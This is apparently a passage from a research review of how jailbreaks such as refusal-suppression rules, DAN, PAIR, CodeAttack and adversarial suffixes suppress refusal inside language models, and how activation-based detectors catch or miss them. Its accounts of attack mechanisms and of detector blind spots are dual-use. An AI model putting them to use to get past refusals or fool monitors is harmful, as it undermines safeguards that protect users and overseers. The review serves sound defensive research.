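In Vicuna 13B, subtracting the refusal-suppression vector stopped all but one of 260 successful jailbreaks, most of which contained no rules against refusing. The exception split the request into fragments for the model to reassemble. The Llama 3.2 3B figures are less certain because they come from only 50 prompts and three types of jailbreak.

The random vector also stopped a third or more of the attacks in most models, so disturbing the activations is enough to break some jailbreaks. Some of the resulting replies were cut off or contained only a line break, so these figures overstate how often the models refused. Of the 20 refusal-suppression attacks on each model, the random vector stopped none in Vicuna 13B, 3 in MPT 7B, 7 in Qwen1.5 14B and 9 in Vicuna 7B, while the refusal-suppression vector stopped all 20 in all four.

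Vectors from other jailbreaks stopped refusal suppression almost as reliably. In Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B, each of these vectors stopped all 20 attacks. The worst result was in Vicuna 13B, where 4 of the 20 attacks still succeeded against a vector derived from requests disguised as encyclopedia articles. The vector for optimised suffixes stopped all 20 attacks in each of the three models for which the researchers built one.

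Two results suggest that, at least in these models, the rules make the model less inclined to refuse rather than only removing the usual refusal phrases. The model refused while the rules were still in the prompt, so banning those phrases can't be enough to prevent refusal. The refusal-suppression vector also restored refusals to prompts that had no such ban.

Subtracting a jailbreak vector could also override an attack without undoing what the attack had done. The vector points away from the harmfulness vector, so subtracting it adds harmfulness, which makes a model refuse even harmless questions. The middle column of the table controls for this by using vectors with no component along the harmfulness direction. These vectors still stopped far more attacks than the random vector did.

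In the models other than MPT 7B, removing the harmfulness component reduced the refusal-suppression vector's advantage over the random vector by between a fifth and just under half. In Vicuna 13B, the average jailbreak vector lost about 70% of its advantage, and only the vector for the style rules kept more of its effect than the refusal-suppression vector. Refusal suppression thus seems to depend less on the harmfulness direction than many other attacks do. A change in how the model treats instructions about wording could explain why the refusal-suppression and style-rules vectors kept more of their effect, though Ball and colleagues did not test that. They also point out that one direction may not capture everything the model represents about harm, so the projection may not remove all of it.

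Subtracting the vectors had side effects. Given one jailbreak prompt about smuggling, the model did little more than repeat that things were illegal. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell by up to 2.8 percentage points in the Vicuna and MPT models, up to 5 in the Llama models and 16 in Qwen1.5 14B. The subtraction stopped nearly all attacks on Qwen, but this may be partly because it damaged the model's general abilities.

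The effect of the shift also depends on the layer. In Qwen1.5 14B, 67% of attacks survived when the researchers built and subtracted the refusal-suppression vector at layer 4, compared with 77% for the random vector. With the refusal-suppression vector, the survival rate dropped to 8% at layer 15, 0% at layer 20 and 2% at layer 25. It rose to 25% at layer 40, where many replies had degenerated into repeated tokens. This fits earlier evidence that the middle layers are the best place to steer refusal.

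In the opposite experiment, Ball and colleagues added the refusal-suppression vector to 70 plain harmful requests. The prompts contained no rules at all, and the models answered about as often as they had under the full attack, or more often:

| Model | Rules in the prompt | Vector added, no rules | Random vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 83.5% | 82.9% | 2.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 72.7% | 87.1% | 18.6% |
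| Qwen1.5 14B | 48.0% | 72.9% | 0.0% |
| MPT 7B | 32.4% | 41.4% | 18.6% |

The text of the rules is therefore not necessary once the activations have shifted. But this experiment alone can't rule out that the vector itself carries an instruction to avoid apologies, which could affect every token of the reply. The vectors from jailbreaks without wording rules are better evidence, because some worked nearly as well. The vector for optimised suffixes made Vicuna 13B answer 79% of the plain requests.

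### How an adversarial suffix lowers the refusal score

Ball and colleagues measured the shift but did not examine how it arises. The closest look at a possible cause is a short experiment by Arditi and colleagues on an adversarial suffix in Qwen 1.8B Chat, a small model.

The researchers found one suffix that reliably prevented refusal. They ran the model on 128 harmful requests that it normally refused, giving it each request alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. At the last token of the prompt, they measured the cosine between the activation and the refusal direction. For comparison, they took the same measurement on 128 harmless instructions.

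The plain harmful requests had a high refusal score, and the score stayed high with a random string attached. With the adversarial suffix, it fell almost to the level of the harmless instructions. Adding gibberish to the end of a prompt is therefore not enough to lower the score.

Arditi and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model that raise the refusal score. Each layer has several attention heads, which separately gather information from earlier tokens and add their outputs to the residual stream. Projecting one head's output onto the refusal direction gives that head's direct contribution to the refusal score. The researchers chose the eight heads that contributed most on harmful requests.

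The adversarial suffix sharply reduced the output of these heads along the refusal direction. At the last token, the heads normally attended mainly to the request, but with the suffix present, much of their attention moved to the suffix. A head's attention weights at a given token add up to one, so weight on the suffix leaves less for other tokens. If a head moves most of its weight from the request to the suffix, it copies forward less of the harmful content that would have raised the refusal score.

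This account is plausible but incomplete. The shift in attention and the drop in output occurred together, but Arditi and colleagues did not test whether restoring the original attention would bring refusal back. The measure also captures only what each head adds directly, not its effect on later layers. The researchers caution that their analysis covers one model and one suffix and does not fully explain the attack.

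### Could readable rules divert attention too?

Refusal-suppression rules may affect attention in the same way, but this is an inference, because Arditi and colleagues tested only the suffix and Ball and colleagues did not measure attention. It is plausible because the second copy of the rules sits between the request and the closing tag, where a suffix would be. This copy often contains more tokens than the request, and training a model to follow instructions may increase its attention to them. In the three models where Ball and colleagues had vectors for both optimised suffixes and refusal suppression, each vector also stopped the other attack.

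The inverted rules are evidence against a simple version of this idea. They have the same layout as the originals, so they should attract a similar amount of attention, yet the model almost never answered when given them. If attention plays a part, the content that the heads copy from the rules must matter, as well as how much attention the rules take from the request. A rule that invites an apology might raise the refusal score by itself, and a rule against apologies might lower it.

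Readable rules can also work in a way that a suffix can't. The first copy of the rules comes before the request, so it can change the activations of the request's own tokens. The heads could then attend to the request as usual, but its tokens would raise the refusal score less.

A direct test would repeat the attention measurements with the original rules, the inverted rules and the style rules, placing each set before the request, after it, or both. If diverted attention explains the attack, the original rules should reduce attention to the request more than the inverted rules do, and restoring that attention should restore refusal.

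### Components that favour refusal or agreement

In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined how seven jailbreaks affected attention heads and MLP layers in five Llama and Vicuna models. The jailbreaks included optimised suffixes, nested stories, requests rewritten as code, and PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request until another model answers it. None of the seven was just a list of rules telling the model not to refuse.

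The researchers first trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless rewrites. They then translated the probes' directions into words by treating them as if they came from the model's last layer. For two of the three kinds of probe, one end of the direction corresponded to words like "Sure" and the other to words like "Sorry" and "cannot". This gave them one word for agreement and one for refusal, with which they scored each component:

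component score = push towards the refusal word − push towards the agreement word

He et al. also use the term "refusal score", but theirs measures a component's effect on predicted words, not an activation's projection onto the refusal direction. They report that jailbreaks weakened the components that favour refusal and strengthened those that favour agreement. On this account, an attack can succeed even if some of the refusal signal remains, as long as the agreement signal is stronger.

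Two attacks with similar success rates can leave quite different refusal signals at the start of the reply, as predicted words in Llama 2 7B illustrate. In an example with an optimised suffix, both "Sure" and "Sorry" were among the five most likely words, and "Sure" gained a clear lead in the last few layers. In an example with nested stories, no refusal words appeared. In a PAIR example, refusal words remained likely up to the last layer.

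He et al. also found a strong correlation between how harmless a jailbroken prompt was according to the probe and how far the key components had shifted. Some of this correlation follows from the method. They used the probe's direction to choose the two words, then used those words to choose the components, so the two measurements were not independent.

### Changes at single tokens

Averages over many prompts can hide differences between them. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, instead looked for the smallest set of changes that would make one particular jailbreak fail. Their method, LOCA, works with features from sparse autoencoders and compares the jailbroken prompt with the plain request that the model refused:

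1. It pairs each token of the jailbroken prompt with a token of the plain request, repeating or skipping tokens where the lengths differ.
2. For every token and feature, it estimates how much copying the feature's value from the plain request would bring the prediction for the first word of the reply closer to that of the refusal.
3. It makes the most effective change, recalculates the estimates and repeats the process, up to 20 times.

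The attacks came from a collection built with 35 jailbreak methods. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of six to eight changes in an early layer brought back the first token of the original refusal. In Gemma 3 27B, it took about nine changes, and these worked only from layer 36 onwards. Two earlier methods that Kumar and Ahuja adapted for comparison mostly failed even after 20 changes. These averages combine different attack methods, so they don't show how many changes a refusal-suppression prompt would need.

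In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, LOCA mostly selected changes to tokens in the user's message. In the middle layers, it tended to select changes to punctuation and the template tokens after the message. This is consistent with the model first computing from the message whether to refuse and then storing the result at the end of the prompt. An attack could interfere at either stage, and a refusal score from the template tokens would show only the outcome.

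In one case study, a jailbreak generated by AutoDAN, an automated prompt-writing method, got the Llama model to explain how to acquire firearms illegally. Two changes at layer 11 restored the refusal. One strengthened a feature for harmful requests at a template token, and the other weakened a feature for harmless programming questions at a punctuation mark. The prompt described the model as being in a "Developer Mode", which may explain the programming feature. Restoring the refusal at layer 3 took five changes, which were harder to interpret. The last one strengthened a feature for harmless questions, which should have made refusal less likely.

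LOCA counts a refusal as restored if its first token matches the first token of the original refusal. Like phrase counting, this is a weak measure for refusal-suppression prompts, because their rules change how a refusal would begin. Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge that the first-token measure sometimes fails, and they also used a classifier to judge the full replies for a subset of the Llama prompts.

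### Features that other features hold down

An attack might also work by keeping a safety feature inactive. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, note that about 99% of the features in a typical dictionary are inactive on any given prompt. Most of these are unrelated to the prompt, but some would respond to it if active features did not inhibit them. Swain and Dutta call the inhibited ones "suppressed features", meaning suppressed inside the model, not by rules in a prompt.

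They work with features from transcoders, auxiliary networks that resemble sparse autoencoders but break down what an MLP layer computes. Each feature receives a score made up of three factors:

CAP = drive × suppression × criticality

Drive measures how strongly refused prompts push the feature to activate, and suppression measures how strongly other active features inhibit it. Criticality is the share of refusals that turn into compliance when the researchers set the feature to zero. CAP stands for counterfactual activation potential.

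Swain and Dutta tested five Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They selected 50 candidate features per model by comparing refused prompts with harmless ones, then switched the features off one at a time. Depending on the model, 78% to 100% of the candidates turned a statistically significant share of refusals into compliance when switched off. For one feature, the share was 82.5%.

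The researchers compared refused requests with PAIR rewrites that succeeded, to see whether real jailbreaks work this way. In the rewrites, the suppression acting on the highest-scoring features was two to four times as strong, and the features' activity fell by up to 80%. In another experiment, they left the refused prompt unchanged and amplified only the suppressing features. Compliance rose on prompts related to the suppressed feature, but amplifying random features had no such effect. This experiment is stronger evidence than the PAIR comparison because a rewrite changes many things about a prompt at once.

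Swain and Dutta's score multiplies a feature's drive, suppression and criticality. They describe it as high only when all three are high, but they express drive and suppression relative to the average feature, so both can be negative and their product positive. By the printed formula, a feature two standard deviations below average on both drive and suppression gets the same score as one two standard deviations above, if their criticality is the same. The experiments that switch features off or amplify their suppressors don't depend on this product.

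These results suggest that in refusal suppression, features that respond to style instructions could inhibit the features that lead to refusal. Swain and Dutta suppose that story features do the same when an attacker recasts a request as fiction. This hypothesis would fit the closeness of the refusal-suppression and style-rule clusters in the Vicuna models. PAIR rewrites contain neither the original rules nor the inverted ones, so testing the hypothesis would require measuring the same safety features under each set of rules.

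## Whether the model still recognises harm when refusal is suppressed

When a jailbreak lowers a model's refusal score, the model may no longer recognise the request as harmful, or it may recognise the harm and answer anyway. Recognising harm here means only that the model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, and that this difference can affect what the model writes.

How a detector can catch an attack depends on whether the attack suppresses only the refusal signal or the harmfulness signal too. Suppose a plain harmful request scores 0.5 for both harmfulness and refusal, and a harmless one scores 0 for both. If an attack lowers refusal to 0 but leaves harmfulness at 0.5, a detector can look for that combination, which neither ordinary prompt produces. If the attack lowers both scores to 0, the prompt looks harmless at that position, and the detector has to read another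 token, another layer or the model's answer.

### Different information at neighbouring tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for signals of harmfulness and refusal at two positions, the last token of the instruction and the last token of the template, which comes just before the reply. They used Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B.

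Leaving out the template tokens that normally follow the user's text lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 85% in Llama 2, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2. The requests were the same in both conditions, so part of the tendency to refuse must arise at the template tokens.

To find out what each position encodes, the researchers averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused and of harmless requests that it answered. They then scored other activations by which average they were closer to:

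s = cos(x, mean of refused harmful) − cos(x, mean of answered harmless)

Harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so comparing them can't show which of the two a token position encodes. Telling them apart requires harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused, such as a question about the easiest way to "sever" one's employment.

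Zhao and colleagues examined harmful instructions that the models accepted and harmless ones that they refused. At the last instruction token, the activations for these exceptions were on average closer to the group that matched their harmfulness. At the last template token, they were closer to the group that matched the model's behaviour. This change appeared from early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2. The researchers also tested neighbouring tokens, but both kinds of exception grouped by harmfulness in all three models only at the last instruction token.

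Some of the closeness at the last instruction token could reflect a shared style, because the refused harmless questions came from XSTest, a collection of harmless questions with alarming words, and the average for answered harmless requests included other XSTest questions. But style alone wouldn't explain why the same refused questions are closer to a different average a few tokens later.

### Steering the two directions separately

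Zhao and colleagues computed a difference in means at each position. They used the one from the last instruction token as the harmfulness direction and the one from the last template token as the refusal direction. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to 94% at layer 9, and the refusal direction raised it to 100% at layer 11. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. Since both directions can produce a refusal, counting refusals doesn't show that the directions represent different things.

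The researchers therefore designed a task in which recognising harm and refusing lead to opposite answers. After each request, they added a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A direction that makes a request seem more harmful should produce "Certainly", while a direction that only promotes refusal should favour "No".

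Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", and subtracting it from harmful requests changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". Adding the refusal direction to harmless requests generally left the answer at "No", and subtracting it from harmful requests did not change it to "No". Zhao and colleagues found similar patterns with other wordings of the question and in Llama 3.

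The evidence is stronger for the harmfulness direction than for the refusal direction. Adding the harmfulness direction can make a model refuse, but here it produced an affirmative word, which is hard to explain unless the direction affects the model's judgement of harm. The refusal direction did not change the answer, but this is less informative. Adding it pushes the model towards "No", which could hide the effect if it also made a harmless request seem harmful. Subtracting it pushes the model towards "Certainly", which could hide the effect if it also made a harmful request seem harmless.

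The two interventions also covered different tokens. The researchers applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the added question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they applied it to every token, including those in the template. Its weak effect on the earlier tokens fits their claim that refusal forms late in the prompt, but the difference in coverage makes the comparison less direct.

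Harmfulness may involve several directions. Zhao and colleagues computed one for each category of harm in Qwen2, and the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for other categories. The corresponding figure for refusal directions was 0.89. Subtracting the hate direction from hateful requests made the model answer "No" every time. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so 32% of the time, and subtracting the average of all the categories' directions did so 52% of the time. A low score on one general harmfulness direction is therefore weak evidence that a model has missed the harm in a request.

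### Jailbreaks that lower refusal and leave harmfulness

Zhao and colleagues applied the same scores, averaged over all layers, to three kinds of successful jailbreak: optimised suffixes, persuasive rewrites of the request, and prompt templates from the automated tool GPTFuzzer. Suffixes and templates generally made the refusal score negative, but the harmfulness score stayed high in some cases. Some persuasive rewrites also made the harmfulness score negative, so those prompts looked harmless even at the last instruction token.

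Latent Guard, a detector that flags any prompt with a positive harmfulness score, caught all the successful template attacks on both Llama models but only 53.5% of those on Qwen2. Nearly half the successful template attacks on Qwen2 therefore scored as harmless.

None of the three categories is refusal suppression. Zhao and colleagues' example template gives the model a brash persona and tells it to stay in character. Other templates may forbid apologies or warnings, as role-play jailbreaks often do, but the study doesn't report them separately, so its results can't show how such rules affect the model's recognition of harm.

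The study also counted refusal phrases to decide which attacks had succeeded. Any unusually worded refusals miscounted as successes would make the model seem to recognise harm under successful attacks more often than it does.

Fine-tuning can also suppress refusal. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness score of those requests hardly changed. This supports the view that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. It doesn't show what a prompt can do, because the attack changes the model's weights.

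### Three attacks on Llama and Qwen

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, used the same two positions to study successful jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They computed both directions by contrasting the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, changing only the token position.

The study used three attacks that work in different ways. DAN ("do anything now") gives the model a persona free of its usual rules. PAIR repeatedly rewrites the request, and CodeAttack hides it in a programming task. The table shows how each type of prompt scored before the model began its reply, at layer 27 in Llama and layer 24 in Qwen.

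| Prompt | Llama: harmfulness | Llama: refusal | Qwen: harmfulness | Qwen: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High | High |
| DAN | High | Low | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| PAIR | Negative | High | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low | Like harmless prompts | Like harmless prompts |

In Llama, the differences in harmfulness also appeared in other layers besides 27. Plain harmful requests and DAN prompts scored high from layer 12 to layer 28, while CodeAttack stayed near zero throughout. PAIR's scores were negative in nearly all layers, most strongly in layers 0 to 4 and 28 to 32.

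Chua and colleagues suggest that PAIR's rewrites resemble educational questions, which the model represents as even less harmful than ordinary harmless prompts. But the first few layers have done little processing, so a strongly negative score there could come from surface features. The harmful requests used for the directions were blunt commands from AdvBench, while the harmless ones came from chat conversations. A polite, wordy rewrite might score as harmless simply because it looks less like a blunt command.

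The results for PAIR also conflict with the paper's general claim that successful attacks suppress refusal before the reply begins. Llama answered even though its refusal direction was active. He and colleagues reported a similar case in Llama 2 7B, where refusal words remained likely up to the last layer during a successful PAIR attack. A high refusal score therefore doesn't guarantee a refusal.

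The evidence for distinct signatures is weaker in Qwen. DAN and PAIR both had moderate to high scores on both directions, with DAN closer to plain harmful requests, so neither showed the clear loss of one signal seen in Llama. The paper also contradicts itself about PAIR, reporting moderate to high harmfulness in Qwen in one passage and consistently negative harmfulness in both models in another. Only the CodeAttack result clearly holds in both Llama and Qwen.

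### Harm signals during the answer

A prompt that looks harmless can still lead to an answer with recognisably harmful content. To look for this, Chua and colleagues computed two more directions from the first 32 tokens of the reply:

harmfulness in the reply = mean(harmful answers) − mean(harmless answers)

refusal in the reply = mean(refusals) − mean(harmful answers)

They obtained the harmful answers by removing the refusal direction from the model's activations, because the unmodified model would have refused.

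In both models, replies to DAN and PAIR prompts scored almost as high for harmfulness as replies to plain harmful requests. Replies to CodeAttack prompts had a weaker signal but were still distinguishable from harmless ones. In Llama, replies to plain harmful requests, DAN and PAIR scored high from layer 8 to layer 28. The harm in a PAIR request could thus become detectable after the model had written part of the answer, even if it was undetectable at the end of the prompt.

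A harm signal measured while the model is answering may reveal little about how the model represented the request. Each new token's activation depends on the text already written, so the model may be recognising harm in its own answer. A monitor could still use this signal, but only after the answer has begun.

Chua and colleagues scored each type of prompt at the reply token where its signal peaked. Scoring at the peak shows that a signal occurs somewhere in the reply, but makes the signal look stronger than it would at a position fixed in advance.

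DAN and PAIR replies also scored high for refusal, even though these attacks had succeeded. Chua and colleagues conclude that refusal returns too late to stop the answer. But the score is hard to interpret, because the refusal direction points from harmful answers towards refusals, so a harmful answer should score low. In Qwen, the harmfulness and refusal directions for the reply had a cosine similarity of 0.69 at layer 27, compared with 0.27 in Llama. Some of Qwen's refusal score could therefore be the harmfulness signal measured a second time.

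HARC trains the model so that harmful requests activate both directions, in the prompt and in the reply. The table shows the judge's average harmfulness rating for Llama's replies, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The middle column shows a control model trained on the same refusals without linking the two directions.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
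| Persuasive rewrites | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| CodeAttack | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

The small improvement on CodeAttack fits its weak harm signal, which gives the method little to amplify. On PAIR, training on the prompt alone helped more than training on the reply alone, giving lower ratings in both Llama (0.08 against 0.11) and Qwen (0.08 against 0.21). Training on the reply should have helped more if the harm appeared only during the reply, so PAIR prompts may contain a usable sign of harm that the original harmfulness direction misses. These tests did not include DAN, so they don't show whether a model can be trained to act on the harm signal that DAN leaves in place.

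### Why the studies seem to disagree

Ball and colleagues found that effective jailbreaks, including refusal suppression, reduced perceived harmfulness in most of the models they tested. Taken literally, this contradicts the finding that a model can still recognise harm under attack. They also cite work by Zou and colleagues in which Vicuna still distinguished harmful from harmless instructions under two types of jailbreak.

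Token position probably explains much of the disagreement. Ball and colleagues built their harmfulness vector and measured their scores at the tag that closes the user's turn. According to Zhao and colleagues, template tokens like this one mainly encode refusal. Optimised suffixes offer the best comparison because both studies tested them. Ball and colleagues found that the suffixes lowered the harmfulness score at the closing tag, while Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness scores at the last instruction token often stayed high. Both results are possible if Ball and colleagues were largely measuring refusal.

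Ball and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and built a second vector by averaging over all the tokens of each instruction. With this vector, the reductions were smaller in every model except MPT 7B, as one would expect if the first vector had contained a good deal of refusal. They did not disappear, so some loss of harmfulness may be real. But the researchers still compared scores at the end of the prompt, so this check can't show what they would have found at the last instruction token.

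The layer also matters, at least in Llama. Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions were most alike around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular at layer 27. Ball and colleagues used middle layers, where the two directions may be hard to tell apart. This explanation doesn't extend to Qwen-2.5-7B, where the cosine between the directions was only 0.05 to 0.17 through most of the network. Chua and colleagues chose layers partly by how well each separated the two directions, so layer 27 shows the separation at its clearest.

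To build their direction, Ball and colleagues used harmful and harmless requests with matched wording, whereas the other two studies compared separate collections. Ball and colleagues' direction is therefore better controlled for wording but less well separated from refusal.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the attacks themselves. Persuasion and PAIR rewrite the request, and both can lower the harmfulness signal at the last instruction token. Suffixes and DAN add text around an unchanged request, and the harmfulness signal often remains. CodeAttack disguises the request and lowers both signals. This pattern is plausible but rests on few attacks, and it has exceptions, including the many templates that looked harmless in Qwen2 and the unclear PAIR result in Qwen-2.5-7B.

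### What this implies for refusal-suppression rules

The only direct measurement of harmfulness under refusal suppression is the reduced score at the closing tag. That score mixes harmfulness with refusal, so it doesn't show whether the model still represents the request as harmful. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Chua and colleagues tested the refusal-suppression rules, and no known study has tracked harmfulness through an answer that those rules produced.

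DAN is the closest comparison to wording rules, because both leave the request intact and work through instructions. In Llama, DAN reduced refusal, but the harmfulness signal remained.

The comparison is open to doubt because a DAN prompt may contain language about breaking rules or ignoring ethics, which could raise the harmfulness score whatever the user asks for. Chua and colleagues can't rule this out because they compared DAN prompts with plain harmful and harmless requests, but not with harmless requests inside a DAN prompt. Refusal-suppression rules don't contain such language, so prompts that use them might have a lower harmfulness score.

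The position of the rules could also weaken the harmfulness signal. The attacker repeats the rules after the request, so the last instruction token belongs to a rule about wording. Harmfulness can still be detected from the activations after a meaningless suffix, but a meaningful list of rules might make the model represent the end of the prompt as being about style.

Researchers could test this by placing the original, inverted and style rules around both harmful and harmless requests. They would measure harmfulness at the last token of the request and at the last token of the rules, then refusal at the last template token. If the original rules suppress only refusal, harmful and harmless requests should remain far apart on the first two measurements and move closer together on the third. If the harmfulness gap disappears between the end of the request and the end of the rules, a detector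 that reads only the last instruction token would miss harm that the model had represented a few dozen tokens earlier.

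## Detectors that read one token position

Ball and colleagues ran each request with and without refusal-suppression rules to measure the shift the rules cause. A deployed detector has only the prompt that was sent. A refusal score of 2, for example, could mean that the rules lowered it from 8 or that the user asked a harmless question. To distinguish these cases, the detector has to compare the score with something else.

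### What to compare a score with

Comparing a new prompt with typical prompts takes the least computation. The designer runs a set of harmless prompts and a set of harmful prompts through the model once, stores the average activation of each set, and measures how close each new prompt's activation is to the two averages. This adds almost no computation, because the model has to compute the new prompt's activations anyway. But a prompt's length, language or subject can put it far from both averages without any attack. A successful attack also tends to move a harmful prompt towards the harmless average, so the detector can mistake it for a legitimate prompt.

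A detector could instead measure the shift directly by removing the rules and running the prompt again. The second run takes about as much compute as reading the prompt the first time, and the model doesn't have to write a second reply. Finding the rules is harder. Wei and colleagues put theirs in a separate list, but an attacker can work them into the request, and many ordinary prompts contain instructions about wording. Attacks that rewrite the whole request leave no separate rules to remove. If the software does recover the plain request, that request's high refusal score is enough to flag the prompt, so the size of the shift adds little.

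A detector can also compare two signals within the same prompt, such as refusal and harmfulness. This doesn't require a second run or knowledge of which words are the rules. It works only if the attack leaves one of the signals in place, and some attacks lower both.

### An example with two scores

The scores in this table are invented.

| Prompt | Refusal | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 8 | 7 |
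| Harmless request | 1 | 0.5 |
| Harmful request with rules | 2 | 6 |
| Harmless request with rules | 1 | 0.8 |

A detector that flags refusal scores above 4 catches the plain harmful request, which the model would refuse anyway, and misses the attack. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 would catch the attack here, but the scores of 1 and 2 are so close that ordinary variation among harmless prompts could cause many false alarms.

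The rule "harmfulness above 4 and refusal below 4" flags only the attack. The plain harmful request fails the refusal condition, and both harmless requests fail the harmfulness condition. An operator who only wants to block harmful requests could drop the refusal condition. It is useful for telling an attack from a plain harmful request, for example to find users who keep trying to get around refusals.

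The last row of the table is the control. People have legitimate reasons to ask for an answer without apologies or disclaimers, and the detector would flag all of these requests if the rules alone raised harmfulness to 5.

Now suppose the attack also lowers the harmfulness score from 6 to 1. The attack then scores 2 and 1, the harmless request with rules scores 1 and 0.8, and the two-signal rule misses the attack. A harmfulness threshold of 0.9 would still separate the two prompts, but each would be only 0.1 from the threshold. No choice of thresholds helps much once both signals have fallen this far.

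### Linear probes

A linear probe learns how to weigh the numbers in an activation from labelled examples:

p = sigmoid(w · x + b)

Here x is the activation, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. The sigmoid function turns the result into a number p between 0 and 1, and the detector flags the prompt if p is above a threshold.

Besides a trained linear layer, He and colleagues used two simpler probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts. One assigns a prompt to the class whose average activation is nearer. The other finds the direction along which the activations vary most and puts the threshold midway between the harmful and harmless medians. All three compare a new prompt with typical prompts, so the choice of training examples largely determines what they detect.

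In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. They applied 35 attack methods, several of them from Wei and colleagues, to 300 harmful requests and ran the prompts on five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. An automated grader judged whether each reply fulfilled the request. The probes read the activation of the prompt's last token, at one layer or averaged over all layers, so they could predict the outcome before the model wrote anything.

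The researchers tested linear probes and two kinds of small neural network. When the training and test prompts came from the same attack methods, the probes that averaged over layers had an accuracy above 80% on two Llama models and Ministral 8B, and at least 70% on Gemma 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Chance accuracy was 50% because the researchers balanced the data between successes and failures.

Kirch and colleagues tested the probes on unfamiliar attacks by training on nine of the ten most successful methods and testing on the tenth, repeating this for each method. Mean accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, and individual probes often did worse than chance. Accuracy was consistently higher only for Ministral, which they describe as having had no safety fine-tuning. They conclude that different jailbreaks work through different features of the prompt.

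The probes may also have learned to recognise the attack methods. On Ministral, one role-play attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, while the median method succeeded 26%. A probe that only identified the method could therefore predict success fairly well on familiar attacks, but would have no basis for predicting the success of a new one.

These probes predict whether an attack will succeed. Every prompt in the training data contained a harmful request, so the accuracies don't measure how often a probe would flag an ordinary user. Most attacks fail, and the median method succeeded 4% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B. If 4% of attacks succeed and a probe correctly classifies 80% of successes and 80% of failures, six out of seven attacks it flags as successful will have failed. An operator might not mind these false positives, since each was still an attempted attack.

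The overall accuracies combine all the attack methods, so they don't show how well a probe would do on refusal-suppression rules. The result for missing methods suggests the training data should include prompts with these rules. It should also include harmless requests with the same rules, or the probe may just learn to recognise the rules.

### Similarity to refusal words

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, built a detector that measures how close a model is to producing refusal words. They designed it for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. It reads only the last token of the prompt, but at many layers:

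1. The designers collect words that are common in the model's refusals. They add related words that rank among the five most likely at any layer when the model reads a harmful prompt.
2. They build a refusal vector r with one entry for every token in the model's vocabulary. The entry is 1 for words on the list and 0 for all others.
3. For a new prompt, the detector passes the activation at each layer through the model's output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Call this list of scores h.
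4. It computes the cosine similarity between h and r at each layer.
5. It adds up the similarities over a range of layers, as the area under the curve, and flags the prompt if the total exceeds a threshold.

The designers choose the layers by comparing six unsafe prompts with six safe ones. They use the range from the first to the last layer at which the gap in refusal similarity between the two sets is larger than at the final layer. In one version of LLaVA, this range was layers 16 to 29.

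Because r contains only ones and zeros, the cosine has a simple form. If the list has k words,

cos(h, r) = (sum of the scores of the k words) / (√k × |h|)

The detector therefore responds to the average score of the listed words, and the total can stay fairly high when a few scores fall. Some of the 20 entries on the published list are typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", but others describe harm, such as "criminal", "deadly" and "illegal". A high total can mean that the model is close to refusing, that the prompt is about something dangerous, or both.

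Jiang and colleagues report AUROC on four sets of prompts:

| Model | XSTest | FigStep text | FigStep images | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.997 |
| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.823 | 0.991 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.764 | 0.910 |

FigStep presents a harmful request as a list for the model to complete, and MM-SafetyBench pairs text with images that show or spell out harmful content. XSTest contains plain requests rather than attacks, so its column measures only how well a detector separates unsafe requests from safe ones with alarming words. HiddenDetect outperformed every other method in the comparison on all four sets. Its average score across the sets was 0.92 on LLaVA, compared with 0.80 for GradSafe, a detector based on the model's gradients.

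The FigStep text result is the most informative about attacks, because half of the 300 harmless prompts asked for steps in a similar format. The harmless prompts for the two image sets came from a general test of image understanding, so a detector could separate them from the attacks partly by image format.

HiddenDetect flags prompts with high refusal similarity, but Jiang and colleagues found that jailbreaks weaken this signal and shift its peak to later layers. Attacks tended to succeed more often when the peak came later. The detector's signal is therefore weakest when an attack suppresses refusal most effectively. Its AUROCs were still high, so the attacks in these tests usually left enough of the signal to distinguish them from harmless prompts.

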